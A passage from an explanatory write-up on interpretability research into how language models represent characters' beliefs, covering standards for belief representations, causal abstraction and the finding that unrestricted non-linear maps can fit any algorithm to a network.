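No single standard is enough. For example, Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures in a network to be roughly coherent, so coherence alone would pick out too many candidates. Uniformity matters because researchers could use a representation that stays the same across subjects to read beliefs in areas where they have no labels to train a probe. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a matter of degree, and admit that this standard departs from some popular accounts of belief, which don't require a believer to have internal representations.

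The known candidates meet some of the adapted standards better than others. The direction that Zhu and colleagues found for "the character believes it" was accurate, but steering along it had very little effect, so it did poorly on use. The pointers in the lookback experiments did well on use but less well on uniformity, because they lay along different directions in two sets of stories. A state that recorded only where the celery was when Alice left could pass on accuracy, coherence and use in stories where nobody peeked. It would fail on accuracy in the window story, so it matters that researchers check these standards on varied stories.

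### When any algorithm fits

Evidence from a model's internals can also fit more than one belief description. Causal abstraction, the method behind the lookback results, requires a map φ from the list of activations h to the algorithm's intermediate results. To swap one intermediate result, researchers compute φ(h), replace the part that represents that result with its value from another story, and convert the whole list back to activations with φ⁻¹.

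Most studies allow only linear maps, which amount to choosing directions in the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible map is allowed, one can fit any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that in each layer, every possible answer has some setting of the activations that would produce it.

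The proof works because, if the activations still identify the whole story, a complicated enough map can compute from them what the algorithm would have stored. It can then choose activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The reasoning that the experiment was supposed to find in the network therefore happens in the map.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested small language models on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". Even in models that had random weights and couldn't do the task, swaps gave the predicted answer 100% of the time with a non-linear map, but with a linear map they came close to this only in a fully trained model.

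Researchers who allow only linear maps between the network and the algorithm may miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly. But if they allow any map, even a perfect fit is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled middle ground, and advise deciding case by case whether there is reason to expect linear encoding. Even linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model solved the task, which suggests that part of the fit can come from the map rather than the model.

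For the celery story, the result means that an unrestricted map could fit both the nested-belief account and the departure rule to the same model, provided the two give the same answers on the stories used. The map couldn't fit the departure rule to the model on the window story if the model answered correctly there, because the theorem covers only algorithms whose answers agree with the network's.

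The belief experiments are less exposed to this problem than the theorem may suggest, because they swapped whole activations or a few linear directions rather than training a powerful map. There is also some support for linearity. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes an algorithm's intermediate result non-linearly, though small networks trained on artificial tasks have done so. But Sutter and colleagues think the wider evidence strongly suggests that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

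Another check is to test the maps on new examples. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map mostly failed on names it hadn't seen in training. One could run the same test for beliefs by fitting two equally simple maps on ordinary stories, one for nested beliefs and one for the departure rule, and then trying both on stories with new characters and a window.
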